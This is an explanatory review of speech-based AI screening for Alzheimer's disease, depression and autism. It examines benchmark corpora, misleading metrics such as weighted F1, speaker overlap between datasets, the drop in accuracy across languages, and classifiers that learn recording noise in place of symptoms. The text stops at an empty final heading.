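# Why speech-based AI screening for Alzheimer's disease, depression and autism degrades across languages, corpora and task types

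## How speech screening works and how it is tested

Speech-based screening uses software to estimate, from a recording of someone talking, how likely that person is to have a particular disorder. A positive result is a reason for a clinician to examine the person properly, not a diagnosis. Much of the research concerns three conditions: Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, which slowly erodes memory and reasoning; depression, a mood disorder; and autism, a developmental condition that affects communication and social interaction from childhood. Diagnosing any of them takes a specialist's time, while recording a minute of speech costs almost nothing.

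*A systematic literature review of automatic Alzheimer's disease detection* (Petti, Baker and Korhonen, 2020) covered 33 studies and found an average accuracy of 89% for telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, and 82% for mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline that falls short of dementia. Studies of this kind usually train and test software on a single corpus, a set of recordings that one team collected under one protocol, with a diagnosis or questionnaire score for each speaker. The same software often loses much of its accuracy on a different language, corpus or speaking task.

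### What the disorders sound like

Trouble finding words may be the earliest sign of Alzheimer's disease. Petti and colleagues link it to pauses, slower speech and fewer ideas, and they attribute repeated words and thoughts to failing memory. *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues, 2019) summarises early findings that people with depression speak more slowly, with lower pitch, a narrower pitch range and more articulation errors. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also lists negative emotion words and simpler sentences as signs of depression, and describes autistic speech as less fluent, with unusual pitch movement that can sound monotonous.

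Each of these signs becomes a marker once software can measure it. Examples are the share of silence in a recording and the share of pronouns among the words. Slow speech is a sign of both Alzheimer's disease and depression, and a flat melody is a sign of both depression and autism. A tired or shy person may also speak slowly and with a flat melody without having any disorder. Researchers therefore look for differences between patients and healthy controls, meaning participants without the disorder whom the same team recorded.

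### From the microphone to a risk score

When a seventy-year-old woman describes a picture for about a minute as part of a screening test, the recording also picks up the examiner's voice and sounds in the room. Many teams first use speaker diarization, in which software marks who is talking when, to remove the examiner's speech. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SIGMA* for a corpus of depression interviews, removing a median of 8% of the turns in the transcript and as much as 37% in some sessions. Teams that skip this step feed the examiner's voice and questions to the classifier along with the patient's speech.

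Software can then measure the sound directly. Ikeuchi, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Linguistic Acoustic Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment Across Interactive and Single-Speaker Speech Tasks*, computed 255 numbers for each recording of a single speaker. Twenty described timing, such as pause lengths, the share of the recording that contains speech, and syllables per second with and without silences. The rest covered pitch, loudness, voice quality and the distribution of energy across frequencies. For conversations, they added seven statistics on how long the participant waited before answering.

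The alternative is to let a neural network find its own description of the sound. Self-supervised speech models such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM learned from large amounts of unlabelled audio, roughly by predicting stretches that the training procedure had hidden. Inside such a network, every short slice of sound corresponds to a long list of numbers, and those numbers turn out to be useful for tasks the network never trained on. Dong and colleagues leave the network unchanged and train only a small classifier on top of it:

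$$e = F(a;\ \theta_{\text{frozen}}), \qquad s = g(e;\ \theta_{\text{trainable}})$$

Here $a$ is the audio, $F$ the pre-trained network, $e$ its representation of the recording, $g$ the classifier and $s$ the risk score. Training on patients and controls adjusts only the parameters of $g$. The drawback is that nobody can easily tell whether $e$ reflects the woman's hesitations or the hum of the room.

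The system also analyses her words. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns the audio into a transcript; Dong and colleagues use the recogniser SenseVoice for Chinese and Whisper for the other languages. The system can then calculate measures such as the ratio of different words to all words, or pass the transcript to a language model that turns it into a text embedding, which is also a list of numbers. Transcripts can still be useful when they contain recognition errors. In *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only* (2021), Luz, Haider and colleagues used automatic transcripts with fairly high error rates, yet their best text classifier got 77% of test speakers right, compared with 65% for the best acoustic one. The gap was far wider in the depression interviews, where Tang and colleagues' predictions agreed well with the true questionnaire scores when they used text alone, but not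 at all when they used audio alone.

The classifier learns from examples to map these numbers to a single score, but it seldom has many examples. In *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020) extracted up to 6,912 acoustic measurements per stretch of speech for a competition with 108 people to train on. When measurements far outnumber people, some combination of them will separate patients from controls by accident or through a shortcut. A shortcut is a cue, such as background noise, that predicts the label in one corpus for reasons unrelated to the disorder.

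Finally, the software flags anyone whose score is above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more patients but also flags more healthy people, and a cut-off that works in one clinic may not work in another.

### What speakers do, and in which corpora

Picture description dominates dementia research, usually with the "Cookie Theft" drawing, a kitchen scene in which a boy takes cookies from a jar while his mother washes dishes. Everyone describes the same scene, so omissions and vague wording are easy to notice. Word fluency tasks test access to vocabulary by giving participants a minute to name as many animals, or words that begin with F, as they can. Story recall tests memory more directly. Reading aloud fixes the words, so speakers differ only in voice, timing and reading errors. In an interview or free conversation, speakers choose their own content and respond to what someone else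 says. Of Petti and colleagues' 33 studies, 28 used some kind of spontaneous speech, mostly picture description or conversation.

The same marker can mean different things in these tasks. For example, a long silence is normal when someone is trying to think of a twentieth animal, but not when they are partway through reading a sentence aloud.

Most published results use one of a small number of corpora, and the table lists the main ones. The PHQ-8 is an eight-question self-report questionnaire on depressive symptoms, scored from 0 to 24. A score of 10 or more usually counts as depressed.

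| Corpus | Language | Speaking task | Speakers | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt | English | Cookie Theft picture; further tasks for the dementia group only | 397 | Clinical diagnosis of dementia (85 unknown) |
| ADReSS | English | Cookie Theft picture | 156 | Diagnosis from Pitt |
| ADReSSo | English | Cookie Theft picture | 237 | Diagnosis from Pitt |
| ADReSS-M | English, Greek | Cookie Theft picture in English, a lion and cub in Greek | 291 | Clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease |
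| TAUKADIAL | English, Mandarin | Three pictures per person | 169 | Clinical diagnosis of MCI |
| NCMMSC | Mandarin | Picture description, word fluency, free conversation | 123 | Diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease or MCI |
| DAIC-WOZ | English | Interview with an on-screen character that a human operates | 189 | PHQ-8 score |
| E-DAIC | English | The same interview, partly run by software alone | 275 | PHQ-8 score |
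| EATD | Mandarin | Answers to interview questions | 162 | Self-rating questionnaire |
| MODMA | Mandarin | Interview, reading, picture description | 52 | Clinical diagnosis and questionnaires |
| Androids | Italian | Reading aloud, interview | 118 | Psychiatrist's diagnosis |
| CPSD | French | Repeating short sentences | 99 children | Clinical diagnosis |
| ASDBank | Dutch | Spontaneous speech | 84 children | Clinical diagnosis |

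Some of these thirteen corpora share recordings, so they provide less independent evidence than thirteen separate corpora would. ADReSS is a selection from the Pitt corpus, which a University of Pittsburgh team recorded between 1983 and 1988, according to *Beyond surface form* (2025). ADReSSo is another selection from Pitt. The English part of ADReSS-M has 237 recordings, the same number as ADReSSo, so the two are probably the same. *MultiConAD* (Shakeri, Farmanbar and Balog, 2025) reports that ADReSS-M's creators warn against combining its English part with other English dementia corpora from the same archive, because speakers may overlap. Ikeuchi and colleagues report that the Mandarin half of TAUKADIAL is the same corpus that circulates separately as Chou.

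The two American depression corpora, both made by the Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California, also overlap. The *DAIC-WOZ Database* contains 189 interviews, numbered from 300 to 492. In the *E-DAIC Depression Database*, the human-operated sessions use the same range of numbers, and the software-run sessions start at 600. The counts are consistent with E-DAIC containing all of DAIC-WOZ, since E-DAIC's training and development sets hold 219 sessions, which would be the original 189 plus 30 software-run ones. The remaining 56 sessions, all software-run, form the test set. Anyone who trains a model on E-DAIC and then validates it on DAIC-WOZ is therefore testing it on people from its training data.

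Speakers and recordings are also easy to confuse. TAUKADIAL has 507 recordings from 169 people, three each, but Dong and colleagues list 508 speakers. For NCMMSC, *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports 123 people, of whom 26 are patients, 53 have MCI and 44 are controls. *VoxCog* (2026) reports the same numbers of patients and controls. Shakeri and colleagues report 280 people, which is most likely a count of recordings.

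### Reading the scores

*Multilingual Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2023) presents a simple baseline for the Greek test set of ADReSS-M. The reported percentages imply that it flagged 15 of 22 patients and cleared 19 of 24 controls. Its sensitivity, the share of patients it flagged, was therefore 68%, and its specificity, the share of controls it cleared, was 79%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, about 74%. Guessing yields 50% however many patients the test contains.

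Weighted F1, which Dong and colleagues also report, needs more care. The F1 score of a class combines precision $\pi$ (of the people the model assigned to the class, the share who belong there) with recall $\rho$ (of the people who belong there, the share the model found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi\rho}{\pi+\rho}$$

The Greek baseline flagged 20 people, 15 of them correctly, and its F1 for the patient class is 71%. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of both classes in proportion to their size, which rewards a model for favouring the larger class. If controls make up a share $p$ of the test set, a model that labels everyone healthy gets a weighted F1 of $2p^2/(1+p)$. The test part of DAIC-WOZ has 33 people below the PHQ-8 cut-off and 14 at or above it, according to *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (2026). A model that never detects depression would have a weighted F1 of 58%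 on that test set and 82% on a group with 88% controls, although its balanced accuracy would be 50% on both.

All of these measures depend on the cut-off. AUC does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{patient}} > s_{\text{control}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{patient}} = s_{\text{control}})$$

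An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is random. Below 0.5 the ranking is reversed, and controls tend to get higher illness scores than patients. Using acoustic measurements, Ikeuchi and colleagues obtained AUCs between 0.67 and 0.79 on five dementia corpora, training and testing within each one.

A model can rank people well and still miss many cases at a given cut-off. Tang and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.89 on the E-DAIC test set with a model that predicts PHQ-8 scores. When they flagged everyone with a predicted score of 10 or more, specificity was 0.90 but sensitivity was only 0.59, and the averaged predictions missed 10 of the 21 people whose actual scores were that high. The model's predictions fall too close to the middle of the scale, which barely affects the ranking but leaves many depressed people just below the cut-off.

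All of these figures are also less precise than their decimal places suggest. ADReSS has 48 test speakers, so one person changes accuracy by about two percentage points. Dong and colleagues' split of MODMA has 16 test speakers, so one person changes it by about six points. *Connected Speech-Based Cognitive Assessment in Chinese and English* (Luz, De La Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports a baseline balanced accuracy of 59% for TAUKADIAL, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 69%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

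### Five ways to test a model

The weakest test shuffles all recordings and holds some back. If people appear more than once, this causes speaker leakage, where the same voice is in both the training and test sets and the model can recognise the person instead of the disorder. If someone shuffled TAUKADIAL and kept a quarter of the recordings for testing, the chance that at least one of a test speaker's other two recordings landed in the training set would be about 94%. Pitt has the same risk because its participants came back for yearly visits.

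A speaker-separated split puts all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. The strictest version, leave-one-subject-out, trains on everyone but one speaker, tests on that speaker, and repeats this for each speaker in turn. Separating speakers prevents leakage between the two sets, but it does not remove anything that all speakers in the corpus share, such as the microphone, the picture they describe, the examiner's habits and the way the clinic recruited its controls.

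Pooling corpora adds variety, but when every corpus appears in both training and test data, a model may be able to guess the label by recognising the corpus. Shakeri and colleagues merged 16 dementia corpora, and the Spanish portion has two sources. One consists of people reading the opening of *Don Quixote*, most of them healthy or with MCI. The other consists of conversations with Alzheimer's patients and has no controls, so every speaker in the Spanish data who isn't reading *Don Quixote* is a patient. Pitt has the same problem on a smaller scale. According to TalkBank, the archive that distributes it, only the dementia group has recordings of the fluency, story recall and sentence tasks.

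A leave-one-corpus-out test trains on all corpora but one and tests on the one left out. The held-out corpus has a different room, equipment and recruitment, and often a different task, so a shortcut learned from the training corpora no longer helps unless the held-out corpus happens to share it. The test works only if none of the held-out speakers appear in the training corpora, which rules out training on Pitt and testing on ADReSS, because ADReSS is drawn from Pitt.

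Zero-shot transfer means using a model on a language or corpus from which it saw no labelled examples. Any leave-one-corpus-out test without local tuning is an instance of it. The test is more demanding when the language is new too, and it then most resembles what a clinic would do if it installed finished software in a country where nobody had collected training data. ADReSS-M comes close to this case. Teams trained on the English recordings, got eight Greek samples to adjust their systems, and had to classify 46 unfamiliar Greek speakers.

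### Three things that can change

Each recording has measurements $x$ and a label $y$, patient or control. Huang and colleagues distinguish three ways a new setting can differ from the old one. An everyday version of the task is guessing from someone's voice whether they have a cold.

The distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, can change. Suppose someone who learned to recognize colds by listening to people face to face now has to do it over a bad phone line that muffles every voice. Colds are as common as before and affect the voice in the same way, but the listener has no experience with muffled voices. A speech model's inputs change in this way when it is used with a new microphone or language.

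The prevalence can change, $P(y)$, which is the share of people who have the disorder. In January a hoarse caller probably has a cold. In July colds are rare, and the same hoarseness more often has another cause. If patients and controls each still sound as they did, sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay put, but the meaning of a positive result does not. By Bayes' rule the odds that a flagged person is ill scale with the prevalence odds:

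$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is now the old prevalence and $\pi'$ the new one. ADReSS is half patients. A score that means an even chance of dementia there means a 10% chance in a population where one person in ten is affected.

The third possibility is that the relation between measurements and label, $P(y\mid x)$, changes. Among people with hay fever, a stuffed-up voice is no longer much evidence of a cold. A change of prevalence also alters $P(y\mid x)$, as the formula shows, but that alteration is predictable and correctable. The harder cases are those where the disorder sounds different or the label means something else. The meaning of the MCI label differs within TAUKADIAL. Luz and colleagues report that the team in Taiwan required brain scans showing shrinkage before it accepted a diagnosis of MCI, while the American team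 relied on memory tests and interviews. Shortcuts can also make the relation differ between corpora. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) concerns one of them, background noise, which can predict dementia in one corpus but not in another.

In practice, tests usually change more than one of these factors at once. The English and Greek halves of ADReSS-M differ in language, picture, country and recording team, so a lower score on the Greek speakers could have several causes. Separating them requires comparisons that hold some of these factors fixed.

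## How large the drop is: one benchmark across three disorders

Dong and colleagues built a benchmark called FEND to compare speech and text models for Alzheimer's disease, depression and autism under identical conditions. It covers 13 corpora in English, Chinese, Greek, French and Dutch, with speakers from childhood to old age. Its depression corpora include D-VLOG, a collection of English video blogs, and CMDC, recordings of 78 Chinese speakers.

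The team tested 15 speech models and 13 text models. It left all of them frozen, put the same three-layer classifier on top of each, and trained every classifier with the same settings. Differences in score should therefore come from the pre-trained representations rather than from tuning effort, but no model does as well as it could. The team also combined WavLM-Large and E5-Large, the best speech and text models overall, in eight ways. One of these, attention, learns how much weight to give each input. Another, tensor fusion, multiplies every speech value by every text value so the classifier can use combinations of the two.

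### The best scores within each corpus

The table gives the highest weighted F1 for speech, text and fusion when training and test data come from the same corpus, though in ADReSS-M the test set is Greek and nearly all the training data is English. The last column gives the highest balanced accuracy of any system. For six corpora, the number of test recordings implied by the published percentages differs from the number Dong and colleagues list.

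| Corpus | Test recordings | Speech F1 (%) | Text F1 (%) | Fusion F1 (%) | Best balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt | 165 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| ADReSS | 48 | 87.5 | 85.3 | 85.4 | 87.5 |
| ADReSSo | 71 | 84.5 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 88.7 |
| ADReSS-M | 46 | 73.8 | 72.3 | 67.3 | 74.2 |
| TAUKADIAL | 120 | 61.7 | 63.4 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 35 | 68.7 | 70.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 |
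| E-DAIC | 56 | 77.0 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 68.2 |
| D-VLOG | 189 | 87.8 | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| EATD | 79 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 86.3 | 72.9 |
| MODMA | 96 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 83.6 |
| CMDC | 18 | 100 | 88.9 | 100 | 100 |
| CPSD | 820 | 95.9 | none | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| ASDBank | 38 | 81.5 | 76.3 | 78.9 | 81.9 |

These figures are optimistic because each is the best of many attempts on the same small test set, and some of the winner's lead is luck.

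TAUKADIAL has the lowest scores. Its training and test data both include English and Chinese speakers, so a change of language cannot be the reason. Its patients have mild cognitive impairment, which affects speech less than dementia does. *Unveil Multi-Picture Descriptions for Multilingual Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection via Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that earlier systems did better in cross-validation on the training speakers but stayed below 60% on the test speakers.

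Fusion beats the best single-input model on only four of the 13 corpora, and on three of those by less than a point. Dong and colleagues count ADReSS as a success because fusion reaches 85.4% and E5-Large only 83.3%, but wav2vec 2.0 Large reaches 87.5% from speech alone. They attribute several of the failures to modality imbalance, in which training favours the stronger input and neglects the weaker one. Two training methods designed to correct this, OGM-GE and PMR, improved the results on most corpora.

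FEND's scores for the two American interview corpora, DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, probably don't come from the official test sets. Every DAIC-WOZ accuracy is a multiple of 1/35, but the test set has 47 people. The development set, which teams normally use to choose between versions of a model, has 35 people, 12 of them depressed, according to Shen, Yang and Lin (2022) in *Automatic Depression Detection*. The E-DAIC scores fit a group of 44 healthy and 12 depressed people, which doesn't match either published count for the official test set. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) gives 39 healthy and 17 depressed people, and Tang and colleagues counted 21 depressed people. The development set also has 56 people and is the likelier source. Ringeval and colleagues put only software-run interviews in the test set, to find out what happens when no human controls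 the on-screen interviewer. The development set includes both software-run and human-controlled interviews, so FEND probably doesn't measure the effect of that change.

### A weighted F1 of 79.6% that detects nobody

EATD shows how misleading weighted F1 can be. Shen and colleagues recorded 162 students, each answering three questions from a virtual interviewer in an app, and counted 30 of them as depressed on the basis of a 20-item questionnaire. FEND's test set has 79 of these students, 68 healthy and 11 depressed. Suppose a model labels all 79 healthy. Its precision for the healthy class is 68/79 and its recall is 1, while its F1 for the depressed class is zero:

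$$F_1^{\text{healthy}} = \frac{2 \times \frac{68}{79} \times 1}{\frac{68}{79} + 1} = 0.925, \qquad F_1^{\text{depressed}} = 0$$

$$\text{weighted } F_1 = \frac{68}{79} \times 0.925 + \frac{11}{79} \times 0 = 0.796$$

Sixteen of FEND's 36 systems, including ten of the 15 speech models, have the same result on EATD, with 86.1% accuracy, 79.6% weighted F1 and 50% balanced accuracy.

The top score on EATD isn't much better. E5-Large has a weighted F1 of 88.2%, but its other percentages imply that it cleared 67 of the 68 healthy students and found only four of the 11 depressed ones. One of the fusion methods may well be the better choice for screening, since it found six of the 11. Its weighted F1 is lower, at 86.3%, because it also flagged six healthy students.

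FEND's uniform training may be part of the problem. Shen and colleagues evened out the number of depressed and healthy examples before training, because a model trained mostly on healthy people learns to favour that label. Their combined speech and text model found 84% of the depressed students, and 62% of those it flagged were depressed. The two studies tested on different splits of the corpus, so their results aren't strictly comparable.

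A model that labels every participant as not having the disorder gets a weighted F1 of 33% on ADReSS, 52% on DAIC-WOZ, 69% on E-DAIC and 80% on EATD. A score of 75% is therefore respectable on ADReSS but poor on EATD.

CMDC has the opposite problem, a perfect score that is hard to believe. Seven of the 15 speech models classified all 18 test speakers correctly. A model whose true accuracy was 85% would do that about one time in 20. Wav2vec 2.0 Base is one of the seven, which is more suspicious because its balanced accuracy is about 50% on DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC and EATD. The CMDC patients may have been much more severely depressed, or their recordings may have differed from the controls' in some way unrelated to depression, but the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

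### Speech or text?

Dong and colleagues conclude that text works better than speech for Alzheimer's disease, speech works better for autism, and the two are about equal for depression. The average weighted F1 across models is 73.4% for text and 70.5% for speech in Alzheimer's disease, 76.7% and 76.6% in depression, and 65.3% and 77.5% in autism.

The autism comparison between speech and text models isn't fair, because the two averages cover different corpora. The text average comes from the Dutch corpus, ASDBank, alone, while the speech average also includes the French corpus, CPSD, where scores are high. Dong and colleagues left text out for CPSD because autistic and other children repeat the same sentences, so the transcripts carry almost no information. On ASDBank, the speech models average 66.5%, only about one point more than the text models, and the best speech model beats the best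 text model by only two recordings out of 38.

In Alzheimer's disease, text models outperform speech models on some English corpora, averaging 85% against 76% on ADReSSo. This advantage disappears when the test speakers are Greek.

### From English to Greek

ADReSSo and ADReSS-M are useful to compare because models learn from the same pool of English speakers in both. Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) report in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* that the English part of ADReSS-M consists of the same recordings as ADReSSo, without the noise removal. The ADReSSo test uses other English speakers from that pool, while the ADReSS-M test uses 46 Greek speakers. The average weighted F1 of the text models falls by 22 points, from 85% on ADReSSo to 63% on ADReSS-M. The speech models lose 11 points, from 76% to 65%, and score slightly higher than the text models on the Greek test.

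How far a text model's score drops depends partly on the languages it was trained on. E5-Large, which was trained mainly on English text, scores 82.3% on Pitt, 83.3% on ADReSS and 87.3% on ADReSSo, but 61.2% on the Greek speakers. Its multilingual counterpart, mE5-Large, scores three or four points lower on each English corpus but reaches 72.3% in Greek. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that multilingual pre-training is important for transfer.

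That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. mE5-Large was right about 34 people and E5-Large about 29. Even in the most favourable case, where mE5-Large was right about all of those 29, a gap of five would arise by chance about 6% of the time. E5-Base, a smaller and equally English-centred model, scores 69.4%, only two people behind mE5-Large. The multilingual mGTE-Base scores 62.4%, lower than several English-centred models. On average, the three multilingual text models score about six points higher than the nine English-centred ones, which weakly supports the same conclusion.

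The speech models show even less of a pattern. The best on Greek is a HuBERT model trained on Chinese speech (73.8%), while the multilingual model XLS-R scores 68.9% and Whisper Medium, also multilingual, is close to chance. Fusion was at a disadvantage here because Dong and colleagues always used the English-centred E5-Large as the text model. Its best result, 67.3%, is below what WavLM-Large achieves on its own.

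The 22-point loss can't be put down to language alone, because the Greek speakers also describe a different picture and the patient groups may differ. Luz and colleagues, who organised the ADReSS-M competition, say the English patients have Alzheimer's disease, but the Greek group can include people with MCI, who are harder to detect.

On the Greek speakers, the organisers' simple baseline does as well as the best of FEND's 36 systems. It describes each recording with 19 numbers, including age and gender, and classifies 34 of the 46 people correctly.

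### Transfer between corpora

In their last experiment, Dong and colleagues trained a fusion model on one corpus and tested it on the others for the same disorder, using the fusion method that had done best for that disorder. Models trained on all-English corpora such as Pitt, ADReSS and DAIC-WOZ mostly scored above 70% to 80% weighted F1. The team calls this strong generalization and attributes it to the shared language and task.

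A simpler explanation for the Alzheimer's results is speaker overlap, since ADReSS, ADReSSo and the English part of ADReSS-M all come from Pitt. FEND trains on 70% of Pitt. If that 70% was chosen at random, about 34 of the 48 ADReSS test recordings are also in the Pitt training set, with a different amount of noise. In a Mandarin depression experiment in *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (Pattanayak, Kango and colleagues, 2026), shared speakers alone raised F1 from 0.628 to 0.856. Of the five dementia corpora, only TAUKADIAL has entirely separate English speakers, and its patients have MCI.

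Sun and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They trained a speech model on the original Pitt recordings and tested it on the Lu corpus, in which 56 other English speakers, 27 of them with Alzheimer's disease, describe the same Cookie Theft drawing. The model's macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of the two classes, was 0.745. The margin of error is about 0.11 in either direction because there are so few speakers, but the model clearly learned something that carries over to new speakers. This model was the best of several versions, and most of those trained on noise-reduced copies of Pitt did worse. A macro-F1 in the 0.70s is therefore believable for a new English corpus that uses the same picture, though FEND's own tests don't establish it.

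The depression results are harder to interpret because Dong and colleagues report only weighted F1 for transfer. A model that flagged nobody would score 69% on E-DAIC and 80% on EATD, within or close to the range they call strong. DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC also appear to share speakers, so a good transfer score between them is weak evidence of generalization. D-VLOG is a separate English corpus, but it consists of video blogs, so transfer from interviews to D-VLOG also changes the speaking task.

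Some of the poor results have more than one possible cause. Models trained on MODMA did badly everywhere, which Dong and colleagues attribute to its unusual tasks and to its having only 36 training speakers. Models trained on ADReSS-M also transferred poorly, which they attribute to differences in vocabulary and grammar. But language can't fully explain any failure on English corpora, since only eight of ADReSS-M's 235 training recordings are Greek. The missing noise removal may also have contributed.

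FEND also trains on only one corpus at a time, whereas a developer would normally train on all the data available. *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (2026) recommends holding out whole corpora whenever depression studies pool several, and *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize* (2026) does the same for Alzheimer's disease.

Dong and colleagues describe transfer for autism as "notably poor" but give no score and leave it out of their cross-corpus chart, so the size of the drop is unknown. They had only two autism corpora, one of French children repeating sentences and one of Dutch children speaking freely, so the poor transfer could come from the difference in language, task or both.

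## Recording conditions as a hidden clue

A model can also predict the diagnosis from the sound of the room or microphone, but this shortcut stops working on any corpus where recording conditions are unrelated to the diagnosis.

### How a room comes to predict a diagnosis

Suppose a memory clinic records its patients in a consulting room with a humming ventilator, while a research assistant records the healthy controls in a quiet university office. During training, a classifier can improve its score by using any difference between the two groups, and a steady hum is much easier to learn than hesitant speech. Differences in echo, recording volume or the microphone's response to different frequencies can also let the classifier tell the groups apart. So can differences in file format, because formats such as MP3 discard parts of the sound to save space.

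Recording conditions can differ between patients and controls without anyone planning it. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026), a paper on a chronic lung disease, warns that recruiting patients through clinics and controls through other channels can lead to systematic differences in device or setting. Matching the groups by age doesn't remove these differences.

In *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*, Amiri and Kodrasi (2024) deliberately linked background noise to diagnosis. They added faint noise to clean Spanish recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 controls, using a different noise for each group, such as a kitchen for one and a living room for the other. A neural network trained on these recordings classified 99.9% of test speakers correctly when the test recordings had the same noises, but only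 54.1% when they were clean. When the researchers used both noises in both groups, the network scored about 70% on noisy recordings and 68% on clean ones. This shows that the network could learn signs of Parkinson's disease from the recordings, but had learned almost nothing about them when trained on the biased set.

A new microphone lowers accuracy much less if it affects patients and controls alike. In *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection*, Ewert, Putze and colleagues (2026) trained models on headset recordings, then filtered the test recordings to sound as if they came from 20 different smartphones, keeping the speakers and their words the same. Balanced accuracy fell from 84% by about 2.5 points on average, and by up to 12.5 points for the worst phone, which strongly weakens frequencies that matter for speech. The study tested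 for voice disorders, not depression or dementia, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a shortcut that stops working can lower accuracy far more than unfamiliar equipment does.

### Detecting Alzheimer's disease from silence

Researchers can test whether recording conditions reveal a diagnosis by deleting the speech and training a model on what is left. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, did this for dysarthria, a disorder of the muscle control needed for speech. On one corpus, a simple classifier correctly labelled 81% of speakers as patients or controls from their speech, and 100% from the stretches without speech. The patients' recordings were much noisier than the controls'.

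Liu, Feng and colleagues applied the test to the Pitt corpus in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*. They took one recording from each of 168 patients and 99 controls and retrained the whole wav2vec 2.0 network on the first 35 seconds, once with the original audio, once with only the participant's speech, and once with only the silences. For comparison, they ran the same tests on a Mandarin corpus of people describing the same picture. They also tested full audio and silence on ADReSS and ADReSSo, whose creators had already removed noise from the Pitt recordings. The table shows the accuracies.

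| Corpus | Full audio (%) | Participant's speech (%) | Silence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2 | 90.3 | 98.9 |
| Pitt, after noise removal | 82.0 | 77.4 | 63.1 |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0 | 73.5 | 57.3 |
| Mandarin, after noise removal | 80.7 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| ADReSS | 80.7 | not tested | 56.7 |
| ADReSSo | 77.7 | not tested | 61.3 |

On the original Pitt recordings, the model did better with silence than with speech. Liu and colleagues also trained a model on participants' speech and tested it on the interviewer's. It correctly diagnosed the participant 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% in Mandarin. An interviewer may speak differently to someone with dementia, but the silence result makes the room or the equipment a likelier explanation. The 83.1% may be too high, because Liu and colleagues don't report whether they excluded interviewer speech from the sessions used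 in training. If they didn't, the model could have recognised the background of individual recordings.

The team removed noise with a program that estimates the steady noise in each frequency band and mutes whatever falls below that level, then evened out the volume. Accuracy on full Pitt recordings fell by 15 points, to 82%, while the Mandarin scores barely changed. The cleaning therefore seems to have removed little information about the disease, and most of the lost accuracy had probably come from recording conditions.

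The 63.1% for cleaned silence probably doesn't reflect a remaining clue, because about 63% of the people in this experiment were patients and a model that always answered "Alzheimer's" would do just as well. The 61.3% on ADReSSo is more worrying. That corpus has almost equal numbers of patients and controls, and a model that only guessed would rarely score so high on its 235 recordings.

The Mandarin result is weaker evidence than it seems because the silence test used only 65 recordings. In each round, the model was trained on 52 and tested on 13. The test would probably still have detected a clue as strong as Pitt's, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

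### How long a pause lasts and what it sounds like

People with Alzheimer's disease often pause for longer, so silence could plausibly predict the diagnosis. *Speech pause and speech rate for evaluating Alzheimer’s and mild cognitive impairment* (Cohen, Divers and colleagues, 2025) combined studies that measured pauses automatically. Pauses were longer than those of controls by about 1.20 standard deviations in Alzheimer's disease and 0.62 in mild cognitive impairment (MCI). If pause lengths follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, these differences correspond to AUCs of about 0.80 and 0.67.

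However, the results varied a lot between studies. Another meta-analysis, *Acoustic Speech Analysis in Alzheimer’s Disease*, found no significant difference in average pause length. Pauses were an estimated 0.3 seconds longer in patients, with a confidence interval from 0.1 seconds shorter to 0.7 seconds longer. For depression, *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* lists longer or more frequent pauses among the most common interpretable findings of 56 studies.

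The model that reached 98.9% accuracy on Pitt must have relied mainly on what the silences sounded like, rather than how long they lasted. Liu and colleagues joined all of a recording's silences into one piece and didn't give the model their durations. Some information about duration may have remained, since short pauses leave more joins, but the team also joined the silences in ADReSS, where accuracy was only 56.7%.

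A developer can measure the pauses, which are the symptom of interest, and then discard most of the sound. In *Leveraging Prompt Learning and Pause Encoding for Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2024), software aligns the transcript with the audio and marks each pause with one of three punctuation marks, depending on whether it lasts under half a second, up to two seconds, or longer. A language model then receives only the marked transcript. Recording conditions can still have some influence, because the software makes more mistakes finding pauses in noisy recordings. For example, if it mistakes noise for speech, pauses will seem shorter than they were.

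### File formats as a clue

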